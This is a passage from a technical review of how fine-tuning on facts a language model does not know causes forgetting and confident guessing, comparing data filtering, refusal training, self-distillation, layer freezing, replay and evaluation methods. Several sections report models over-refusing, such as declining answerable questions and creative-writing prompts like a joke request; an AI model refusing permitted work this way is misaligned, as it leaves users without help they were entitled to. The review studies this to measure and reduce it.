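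| 3 questions with both answers supporting, at most 2 contradicting | 100 | 65 | 3,198 | 49.8% |

When Recall Rewrite used the same test of knowledge but added 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused about a quarter as many biographies. The share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below the 45.1% for UNIT-cut, which refused almost nothing. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage in the main comparison therefore seems to come from the refusals it adds rather than from more accurate cutting.

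Stricter cutting helped on biographies when the number of refusals stayed about the same. With the last requirement in the table, the model refused about as many biographies as with the default, but it made more true claims and a larger share of its claims were supported. On WildHalu, however, the stricter requirement reduced the number of supported claims from 6,006 to 5,206 without making the answers more accurate. I would not choose a threshold from these results alone, since each row describes a single model and the two tests disagree. A developer can treat the threshold and the number of refusals as separate settings and try a few combinations.

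### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods in the main comparison differ in many ways, including the model that wrote the final text. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test in which only the selection of claims changed. They used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. From each answer, they kept all the material that required no stored knowledge and a random selection of the claims that did, chosen so that Qwen3-4B-Base knew all, half or none of them.

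| Known share of the claims that call for knowledge | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Share supported, biographies | FActScore, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 | 79.0% |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly the most accurate. The prompts and the number of refusals did not change, so this is the best evidence so far that unknown claims in long, realistic answers make a model less accurate.

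The similarity of the lower two rows is more surprising. Replacing the remaining known claims with unknown ones made almost no further difference, whereas in the experiments on short answers the harm kept growing as the unknown share approached 100%. One reason may be the length of the training answers. Unknown claims are scarcer, so the answers without any known claims were the shortest, and the model trained on them wrote biographies with about 19 checkable claims each, compared with 22 for the half-known set. Shorter biographies tend to be more accurate, which could have hidden some additional harm.

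The refusals suggest another reason. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet the resulting models refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies. The set with only known claims paired answers with topics the student knew and refusals with topics where it lacked something important, so it could learn to refuse when it did not know. The half-known set also included hundreds of confident answers full of things the student did not know, which removed that connection. Kang and colleagues similarly found that, on trivia questions, "I don't know" targets taught a model when to abstain only if they matched what it knew. If this is right, most of the damage to abstention happens well before the unknown share reaches half.

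The share of known claims cannot fully explain accuracy, though. In the original Open Assistant answers, 79.4% of claims were known, and standard SFT on them produced biographies with 36.0% of claims supported. The set with no known claims did slightly better, at 39.1%. That set also had fewer examples, shorter answers and 302 refusals, any of which could have helped. A developer should therefore compare a filtered training set with a rewritten set of the same size and answer length, not only with the original data.

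### Keeping the answer and marking the doubt

Cutting and relabeling withhold information a user might have wanted. The alternative is to leave the answer as it is and train the student to mark which parts are uncertain.

The main version of R-Tuning does this for short answers. Every training example keeps its true answer, followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The target then continues with "I am sure" if the base model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to replacing the answer because replacement discards true answers that could be useful in training. It also lets a user or program see both the answer and how confident the model is.

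The R-Tuning paper measured whether models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, using average precision, which is 100% if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU exam questions from the training subjects, R-Tuning raised average precision from 51.9% to 68.9%. On ParaRel questions from the training topics, the improvement was less than half a point for every model, and on new ParaRel topics LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6%) than without it (78.1%).

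Zhang and colleagues also asked questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. The R-Tuning models declined to answer or expressed doubt on 87% to 99% of them. But all the questions in that test were unanswerable, so a model that always expressed doubt would have scored 100%.

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to long answers with a method called UNIT. It finds uncertain claims in the same way as UNIT-cut but leaves the answer intact and adds a "reflection" section at the end that lists those claims. For Student B, the section would mention the capital of Toledo District, the boats and Lubaantun. When Wu and colleagues compared the answers without these sections, UNIT models were about as helpful and truthful as models trained on the plain data.

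The notes themselves were much less successful. Wu and colleagues scored them by honesty balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it did not flag. Across all their training sets, UNIT scored between 50.5% and 54.7%, only slightly above the 50% expected from flagging claims at random. For example, a model that flags 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones would score (30 + 78) / 2 = 54%, near the top of that range. A user who relied on its notes would miss most of the errors and doubt many correct statements.

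The models did learn part of what the notes were supposed to teach. When Wu and colleagues tested whether the flagged claims were uncertain (had high claim-conditioned probability scores) rather than false, UNIT scored 59% to 72% whenever LFRQA was in the training set. So the main weakness is the uncertainty measure, which poorly predicts whether a claim is true. A developer could write the notes from recall probing instead, but Becker and colleagues did not test this.

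Another drawback is that, even with better notes, the student still learns to produce the unknown claim that precedes each note. If interference causes forgetting, learning "Punta Gorda" can disturb the student's memory of other capitals whether or not "I am unsure" follows. These methods are more suitable when users can check the details than when the developer mainly wants to protect what the student already knows.

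### What laboratories report doing

At least two developers have described checking their models' knowledge during post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. In Meta's procedure, Llama 3 writes a factual question about a passage from the pre-training data, then answers it several times without seeing the passage. Llama 3 then uses the passage to judge whether each answer is correct and whether it is informative. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the target answer.

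Requiring the answers to be informative singles out cases where the model confidently makes something up. Starting from pre-training data also means the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to write reference answers. The passages sometimes contain errors, so Meta added a limited amount of labeled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar procedure at Microsoft. The developers ran the base model several times on trivia questions and had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a refusal for each. GPT-4o also turned each question into one that nobody could answer, for example by asking when "Edgar Greenwood" crossed the Atlantic instead of Amelia Earhart. The targets for SFT depended on the base model's results:

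| Question | Target answer |
|---|---|
| The base model is usually right | The correct answer |
| The base model is usually wrong | A refusal |
| Nobody could know the answer | A refusal |

A later round of DPO covered the questions in between, teaching the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal where it was sometimes right, and a refusal to a wrong answer where it was sometimes wrong. The resulting order of correct answer, refusal, then mistake is the one Schulman and Goldberg wanted from reinforcement learning. According to the report, phi-4 would "almost never admit to ignorance" without this training. The finished model still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up but plausible name.

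Both procedures add new short questions to the training data, but neither removes unknown facts from the long answers already in it. The known-share test suggests that this could limit their effect, since 302 refusals had almost no effect when half of the claims in the other answers were unknown. The laboratories probably used many more refusals, and Microsoft reinforced them with DPO, so the test result is only a reason to check whether their procedures are limited in the same way.

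More recent reports describe thorough filtering of other kinds. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists the filters behind an SFT set of 871,000 examples. They remove endless repetition, harmful content, personal information, unnatural mixtures of languages and questions that overlap with benchmarks. None of them compares the answers with what the base model knows. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering in several stages and, for reasoning data, checking whether a program can verify the final answer. This check is useful, but its result doesn't depend on what the student knows. Developers may do more filtering than they publish.

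A developer who adds refusals also has to keep later steps from undoing them. A filter that removes refusals, like the one LFM2's developers used, would delete them before training if it ran after the relabeling. Later reinforcement learning can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterward.

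Training after SFT can also make a model refuse more often. When Becker and colleagues tested the published versions of OLMo 3 7B, the model refused to write 9 of 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%.

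## Training choices that limit the damage

Even a carefully edited training set will contain some facts the student does not know, because no test of what it knows is fully accurate. Some developers have to train on answers they cannot edit. In both cases, developers can reduce the harm by changing how they train.

### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the version of the student that scores best on a separate set of questions, and it takes almost no extra work. It worked in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment because PaLM 2-S learned the Unknown examples late in training.

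The result depends on what the separate questions measure. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and after each epoch they tested it on facts that the base model had reliably known:

| Epochs of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known facts | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |

A larger model also scored the answers to 200 ordinary instructions, and the fourth epoch scored highest. A developer who chose that epoch using only these scores would not have noticed that factual accuracy had fallen 6.6 points since the third. The separate set therefore needs to include questions about known facts.

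Early stopping is harder when the training set covers many tasks, because the model has one set of parameters and training stops for every task at once. Suppose the model learns to answer short questions in one epoch but needs four to learn to write working code. It will still be bad at coding if training stops after the first epoch, but continuing to the fourth gives it three more passes over the unknown facts.

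The method also depends on the harm coming late, and in several experiments it came early. Wu and colleagues found that more specialist material in long answers made biographies less truthful after three epochs. Dang and colleagues measured large losses on short answers after one epoch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, the small transformer lost much of its knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people.

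A model can pick up a habit of guessing early in training because guessing takes much less learning than the facts themselves. In the example of the 400 painters, the student only has to learn that the answers are towns and how common each town is, which it can do long before it memorizes who was born where. Early stopping did not prevent guessing in PaLM 2-S. At its best epoch, the version trained on true answers still answered every test question and got most of them wrong.

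### Freezing the layers that store facts

A developer can also freeze some of the parameters, which means leaving them unchanged while training the rest. Since the feed-forward layers seem to store most facts, a student that trains only its attention layers might learn how to answer without learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5-1.5B and their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts:

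| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Input side of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Output side of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with only known facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

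Training only the attention layers prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. The intermediate results suggest that forgetting depends more on how much new material the model learns than on which parameters learn it. Freezing parameters also slightly reduced the number of known training questions the model answered correctly.

The advice for larger models is less clear. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block still causes forgetting, and that only one of its matrices should change. But the detailed results they cite are the same ones used in the table above, where training the whole block worked best. A developer with a larger model should try both approaches.

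Freezing may not prevent guessing. Student B could fail to learn "Punta Gorda" and still learn to name some town confidently, because none of its target answers is "I don't know". The test cannot detect this because it contains only questions that the base model answered correctly.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation is for developers who do want the student to learn the new facts. The student trains on the target answers as usual, but a second term in the loss penalizes it for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, called the teacher:

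loss = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ))

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. The z's are each model's raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The temperature τ controls how much the most likely tokens dominate the comparison, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

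Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the question format. They then froze a copy as the teacher and continued training on the mixture of known and unknown facts, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

The two terms appear to conflict, because the teacher prefers a different answer to any question it cannot answer correctly. A simplified case shows how the student can satisfy both. If λ and τ are both 1, the loss for a token is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the target, which puts 100% on the correct word, and the teacher's predictions. Suppose Student B's teacher gives "Punta" 0.002 and "Belmopan" 0.50:

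| Next word | Teacher | Target | Student with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punta | 0.002 | 1 | 0.501 |
| Belmopan | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All other words | 0.498 | 0 | 0.249 |

"Punta" becomes the most probable word, so a student that always chooses the most likely token has learned the fact. But the word's probability is much lower than it would be after ordinary SFT, so if the developer samples answers at random, "Belmopan" will still appear fairly often.

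In the experiment, self-distillation reduced the fall in held-out accuracy from about 15 points to 2 and hardly reduced the number of new facts learned. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with several methods that restrict changes to the parameters instead of the predictions:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters toward zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
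| A penalty for moving away from earlier parameter values | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parameters that seem most important | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

These results use the best setting for each method. A stronger form of elastic weight consolidation kept held-out accuracy at 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. LoRA is popular because it needs less memory and compute than full fine-tuning, but these results suggest that it offers only modest protection. A limit on how far the parameters move restricts harmless changes as well as harmful ones, while self-distillation directly discourages changes to the answers.

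Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B had about 95% held-out accuracy after self-distillation, compared with 85% or 86% after ordinary SFT. The benefit was larger for MaybeKnown facts, on which these two models scored 62% to 65% after self-distillation and 45% to 49% after SFT. Self-distillation did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter model with WeaklyKnown facts.

Of the teachers tried, the checkpoint saved after one epoch worked best, and later checkpoints had already begun to forget. Using the base model as the teacher slowed learning and gave the worst held-out accuracy, perhaps because it had not yet learned the question format.

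The student also doesn't have to match all of the teacher's predictions. Matching only the 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points, but matching 76 random ones left it at about 10, the same as ordinary SFT.

### The test on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues used the Alpaca data to check whether freezing and self-distillation work on ordinary instructions, where facts are scattered through the answers. A language model picked out the examples that contain facts, and SliCK sorted those facts by how well the base model knew them. The researchers used these labels only for testing, so the students trained on the plain Alpaca data. Self-distillation used the same settings as in the earlier experiment. The second column shows how often the judge preferred the model's answers to the reference answers, with ties counted as half. The base model scored about 39%.

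| Training | Answers preferred, fourth epoch | Final accuracy on known facts | Drop from the peak of 86.9% | Change since before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points | +4.3 points |

Both methods kept factual accuracy higher to the end, but the attention-only model was probably slightly worse at following instructions. The test had only 229 factual questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions. The judge's scores for the same base model varied by 2 points between runs, so self-distillation's apparent advantage in answer quality could be chance.

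Ordinary SFT reached the peak of 86.9% after its third epoch. Stopping there would have preserved known facts at least as well as freezing or self-distillation, although the judge preferred the answers from the fourth epoch. The advantage of those two methods in this test is that the developer doesn't have to find the right moment to stop.

### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing earlier training data into the new data so that the model keeps training on what it has already learned. *How do language models learn facts?* tested this on the small transformer that had learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people. The researchers trained it on biographies of 4,000 new people and mixed in biographies of the original people at different rates.

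Replay made the initial collapse in accuracy on the original people less severe, though it did not prevent it, and helped the model recover some of the lost knowledge later. The researchers got similar results with the simple network that had no attention.

This was a favorable test because the replayed biographies described the same people as the test questions. A developer can replay only a tiny part of what a large model has learned, and usually can't access the original data for a model someone else built. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, half of the training examples were known facts, a form of replay. The model still answered 99.0% of those correctly at the end, but its accuracy on held-out known facts fell to 78.0%, so replay evidently protected the facts it included far better than the rest.

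### Known facts at the end of training

The order of the data also matters. Dang and colleagues' method, KnownPatch, puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. They tested it in the worst case, where all the earlier facts were new to the model. The known facts made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. For comparison, they trained one model on the same examples in random order and another on known facts only.

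With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of the model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real questions was slightly higher. Even 5% worked much better at the end than mixed in at random. Both versions used the same examples, so the improvement must come from the order.

KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final training examples. For instance, a model whose training ended with known birth years and universities became better at recalling majors. This suggests that the method does more than refresh particular facts. Dang and colleagues found that it also restored the model's attention to people's names.

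A developer needs only a small set of reliably known facts to try this, and these are far easier to collect than labels for a whole training set. But the comparison measured accuracy only on facts the model already knew. A developer who also wants to keep the new facts should test them separately, because the last stage of training could reduce the model's accuracy on them.

### Penalizing overconfidence

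In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) try to make the student less confident about doubtful claims during training. They took DeepSeek-V3's answers to real user requests, extracted the factual claims, and gave each sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. A sentence that relies on an earlier one takes on the earlier sentence's score if that score is higher. For example, if the sentence naming Punta Gorda as the capital has a score of 0.5, a later sentence about boats from "the capital" has a score of at least 0.5.

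For each token in a factual passage, the method can add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = risk × −ln(1 − p)

Here p is the student's probability for the target token, so the penalty grows with the student's confidence in that token. The penalty applies only if the target is already the student's most probable token and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by 1 − risk and the difference goes to the other tokens. Xu and colleagues average the penalties and multiply the average by a small weight, 0.1 in the main experiments.

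Suppose the risk for "Punta" is 0.5. At first, Student B assigns "Punta" a probability of 0.002 and ranks "Belmopan" higher, so no penalty applies and the ordinary loss raises the probability of "Punta" at full strength. Later, the student assigns 0.90 to "Punta" and 0.05 to its nearest rival. Halving the probability of "Punta" gives 0.45 and the rival's rises to 0.275, so the penalty applies because "Punta" is still ahead.

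By this formula, PRISM limits the probability the student assigns to a doubtful fact but does not stop it from learning the fact. Oddly, the second condition also means that PRISM never penalizes a token with the maximum risk of 1, because its probability would fall to zero and it could not remain the most likely token.

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary SFT, with NOVA's data selection, and with SEAL, a 2025 method that gives the student an extra token for rejecting a target it cannot support. SEAL then uses the probability of that token to steer the model away from risky text when it writes. The table shows average scores on three factual tests and on four general tests covering exam questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions:

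| Base model | Tests | SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Factual | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 75.4 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 73.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 47.3 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 |

PRISM had the best factual average for every model, but its gains over SFT were only 0.5 to 2.8 points. On Qwen3-4B, changing the penalty weight to 0.01 or 0.5 brought the factual average slightly below that of SFT. The instruction-following score varied between 52 and 63 with no clear pattern as the weight changed, so differences of a point or two may well be noise.

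The factual tests also supplied reference text. PopQA and TriviaQA questions came with five retrieved passages, and the third test checked whether answers agreed with a given document, so the results provide little evidence about guessing from memory. PRISM's risk scores don't depend on what the student model knows, and a well-supported sentence can still be new to it.

### Continued pre-training or retrieval

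Sometimes a developer wants the model to learn the new facts, for example about a company's products. Becker and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to teach them, because a model needs a lot of text to learn a fact reliably and fine-tuning sets are comparatively small. They recommend continued pre-training or retrieval instead.

In continued pre-training, the base model continues to train on next-token prediction, using documents that contain the new facts. If this works, the model already knows the facts in the target answers when SFT begins. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that adds the relevant facts this way before SFT.

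Dang and colleagues used the same approach to prepare their experiments, and their results suggest how much text a model needs to learn new facts. They wrote between 5 and 50 differently worded biographies of each invented person and continued pre-training the model on them. They then taught it to answer questions using known facts about other people. The model correctly answered 44% to 65% of the questions about the invented people, depending on the type of fact. A single mention of a fact in a target answer is unlikely to teach it more reliably.

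Continued pre-training can also damage old knowledge. In a further experiment, Dang and colleagues gave the model a second round of it, this time on questions and answers. They either used only known facts or made all the birth years new, then tested birth years that the model had learned earlier:

| Second round of continued pre-training | Accuracy, all facts known | Accuracy, birth years new |
|---|---|---|
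| Original settings | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| One example per update instead of 16 | 41.9% | 1.9% |
| Ten times as much data | 81.7% | 13.0% |

The damage was much worse in the versions with more parameter updates. Lack of practice may explain some of the gap, since only the first model kept answering questions about known birth years. Even so, introducing new facts before SFT clearly does not make them safe by itself.

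Repeated updates can also make a model forget earlier facts. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that a transformer trained on facts about one group of people after another learned later groups more easily, but forgot earlier groups much faster than it learned new ones. A developer who adds new facts every month should check each time that the model still knows the old ones.

Retrieval avoids this problem by finding relevant documents when a user asks a question and putting them in the prompt. The parameters don't have to change, and the developer can correct a fact by editing a document. If the training examples also include the documents, the student learns to read the answer from the prompt instead of supplying it from memory. The target answers must then agree with the documents. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier study that made a model more faithful to retrieved text by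 removing training examples that were not faithful to it.

Retrieval still leaves many errors. The Qwen3-4B model that Xu and colleagues trained by ordinary SFT answered 58.5% of PopQA questions and 69.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly when given five retrieved passages for each question. The passages may not have contained the answer, or the model may have misread them.

Retrieval is usually better for facts that change or that users need to trace to a source. Continued pre-training makes more sense for a large, stable body of knowledge that the model has to use without retrieved documents, provided the developer can supply many phrasings of each fact and some of the earlier training data.

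### What preference optimization and reinforcement learning add

Most assistants go through further training after SFT, and this can change how often they guess. The table adds Becker and colleagues' accuracy results for OLMo 3 7B, whose refusals rose with each later stage. The reinforcement learning used tasks with automatically checkable answers. For comparison, the last row shows the same base model after SFT on answers edited by Recall Rewrite. The fifth column is an estimate that removes the refusals, which FActScore here counts as perfect answers:

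| Training | Biographies refused, of 500 | Supported claims | FActScore | FActScore without refusals (estimate) | Share of claims supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 77.9% |
| SFT and DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 76.6% |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 72.4 | 49.1 | 78.5% |
| SFT on Recall Rewrite data only | 120 | 3,730 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 82.7% |

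FActScore rose by 37.7 points from SFT to the final model, but by only about 16 excluding refusals. Some of those 16 points may also come from the model refusing to write about the most obscure people, which left easier subjects. The model didn't improve only by saying less, because it made slightly more true claims in total than after SFT, while the number of false claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500.

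On WildHalu, where refusals were rare, the later training stages made little difference. Recall Rewrite did better there without further training, although its data differed from the data used for the published models. Becker and colleagues did not test whether Recall Rewrite's benefits add to those of DPO and reinforcement learning.

More supervised data did not have the same effect. Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on the much larger Tülu 3 collection, refused only one biography request, and evidence supported 34.4% of its claims. Qwen's own fully trained version refused 243, and evidence supported 60.5% of the claims in the biographies it did write.

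Reinforcement learning can make a model less cautious. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reported that models refused less often after this training, and Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect depends on how the training rewards abstention. A developer who wants fewer guesses should therefore score "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a right one.

### Which choice fits which aim

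| Aim | Suitable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a format or style without new facts | Train only the attention layers | The student may still learn to guess |
| Learn new facts during SFT and keep the old ones | Self-distillation | Each training step also needs the teacher's predictions |
| Reduce forgetting with little extra work | Early stopping, checked on known facts | One stopping point may not suit every task |
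| Repair recall after training on many unknown facts | KnownPatch | The student may lose some of the new facts |
| Add a large, stable body of knowledge | Continued pre-training on varied documents, with old data mixed in | It takes a lot of text and can still cause forgetting |
| Answer from facts that change or need a source | Retrieval | The right document may be missing |
| Make the student decline when it doesn't know | Preference optimization or reinforcement learning that rewards abstention over errors | The student may refuse questions it could answer |

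## Checking whether the fine-tuned model improved

Each of these choices gives something up, and a single score can hide what. A model that refuses half its questions may look more truthful, and one that has forgotten facts may still score higher because it has learned the question format. A developer therefore needs several measurements, taken before and after fine-tuning:

| Measurement | Harm it detects |
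|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out facts that the base model knew | Forgetting |
| Wrong answers and abstentions on facts it did not know | Guessing |
| Share of claims in long answers that evidence supports | Forgetting and guessing together |
| Number of supported claims | Loss of useful detail |
| Refusals of requests the model could have handled | Too much caution |
| Helpfulness on ordinary instructions | Damage to the habits that SFT should teach |

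A base model hardly follows instructions, so a model trained by ordinary SFT on the unedited answers is the better comparison for the last two measurements.

The first two can share one set of short questions. Before training, the developer finds out which answers the base model knows, using SliCK or recall probing. After training, the developer sorts the replies in each group into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose the base model knew 600 of 1,000 answers, and two fine-tuned versions gave these (invented) results:

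| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts: right | 530 | 535 |
| Known facts: wrong | 65 | 20 |
| Known facts: abstained | 5 | 45 |
| Unknown facts: right | 10 | 5 |
| Unknown facts: wrong | 380 | 95 |
| Unknown facts: abstained | 10 | 300 |

Both versions are 54% accurate, but Version 1 has forgotten 65 facts and guesses at almost everything it doesn't know. Version 2 gives about a quarter as many wrong answers, though it needlessly declines 45 questions. The few right answers to "unknown" questions come from lucky guesses or from facts that the first test mislabeled as unknown.

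Learning the question format can hide forgetting. For example, the model that Kaplan and colleagues trained on Alpaca with ordinary SFT finished only slightly below the base model on known facts, but well below its own peak during training. A version trained only on known facts is a better reference than the base model because it learns the same format without the new facts.

### How refusals raise FActScore

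Becker and colleagues count refusals as fully supported, which helped their Recall Rewrite model score 76.4 on biographies with 252 of 500 requests refused. Removing the refusals gives the average for the biographies it wrote:

(500 × 76.4 − 252 × 100) / 248 = 52.4

The same calculation for standard SFT, which scored 34.1 with 4 refusals, gives 33.6. Recall Rewrite's lead shrinks from 42 points to 19.

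Even 19 points is too generous, because the two averages cover different people. Becker and colleagues also compared the models on the 248 people that both wrote about. The last row of the table is an estimate for the people that only the standard model wrote about, calculated from its totals:

| People | Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
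| Both models wrote | Standard SFT | 14.7 | 15.6 | 49% |
| Both models wrote | Recall Rewrite | 10.3 | 8.0 | 56% |
| Only standard SFT wrote | Standard SFT | 5.7 | 20.7 | 22% |

Across all claims, evidence supported 36.0% of the standard model's and 56.2% of the Recall Rewrite model's, a gap of 20 points. When the models are compared on the same people, the gap is about 8 points, so most of the apparent gain in accuracy came from leaving out the harder subjects.

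The refusals still had some value. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The figures in the table suggest that refusing removed about 1,400 true claims and 5,100 false ones, and that writing shorter biographies of the remaining people removed another 1,100 true claims and 1,900 false ones. Refusing therefore removed about 3.6 false claims for each true one lost, compared with about 1.7 for the shorter biographies.

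The standard model wrote 248 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model refused to write, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, when asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the standard model made up a Swedish singer, while the Recall Rewrite model refused. Its refusals were less often justified on WildHalu, which covers places and things as well as people. Of the 55 requests it refused there, the standard model had answered 8 mostly correctly. One was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were true.

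The automatic fact-checker can accept a vague claim such as "she has released several albums" even when the singer is fictitious. Becker and colleagues also leave out claims that the retrieved evidence neither confirms nor refutes, so making claims that are hard to check doesn't lower a model's score. A developer should count those claims too, and read a sample of the answers.

### Whether the model refuses the right questions

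Becker and colleagues tested refusals with UnknownBench, which has three parts. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, NEC contains questions about invented concepts, and RefuNQ contains real questions with some words replaced by the names of things that don't exist. The researchers made half the questions in each part answerable. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions.

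The two figures also show how many answerable questions the model refused. For every 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions in RefuNQ, the Recall Rewrite model refused 79 of the unanswerable ones. These made up 62.6% of its refusals, so it refused about 126 questions in all, including about 47 answerable ones.

| Test | Model | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused (calculated) | F1 | Accuracy |
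|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Standard SFT | 56.6% | 83.1% | 12% | 67.4 | 72.6% |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 74.0% | 23% | 68.7 | 70.8% |
| NEC | Standard SFT | 43.9% | 79.0% | 12% | 56.4 | 66.1% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 71.4% | 27% | 68.8 | 69.9% |
| RefuNQ | Standard SFT | 50.7% | 67.7% | 24% | 58.0 | 63.3% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 62.6% | 47% | 69.9 | 65.9% |

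Recall Rewrite has the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on all three tests. But a model that refused every question would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. That would beat standard SFT on two of the tests and come within about 3 points of Recall Rewrite on all of them. Accuracy, the share of questions that the model correctly refuses or correctly attempts, is harder to inflate, since refusing everything scores only 50%. Recall Rewrite improves accuracy modestly overall, gaining 3.8 points on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ but losing 1.8 on FalseQA.

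A question is "answerable" here if an answer exists, but a model with 4 billion parameters may not know that answer. Some of the refusals that lower Recall Rewrite's precision may therefore be what a developer wants. To count them, the developer would need questions labeled by whether the particular student knows the answer.

Some refusals are plainly mistakes. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. It satisfied the instructions on 13.3% of those 30 prompts, compared with 66.7% for standard SFT. On the 504 prompts where its reply contained no refusal phrase, the two models scored almost the same, at 56.3% and 56.5%. Its lower overall score therefore comes from refusals rather than a general loss of ability. The refusals probably come from the training data, in which the rewriting model had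 turned the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" into a refusal.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common benchmarks encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, is graded by a model whose instructions could lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

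These scores affect fine-tuning through the data, settings and checkpoints that developers choose to keep, not through the SFT loss. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, for example, relabeling unknown facts prevented about five wrong answers for each right answer lost, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the relabeling.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong one, the threshold for answering given earlier for reinforcement learning becomes

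p > L / (1 + L)

The developer sets the threshold at t by choosing a penalty of L = t / (1 − t). A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2).

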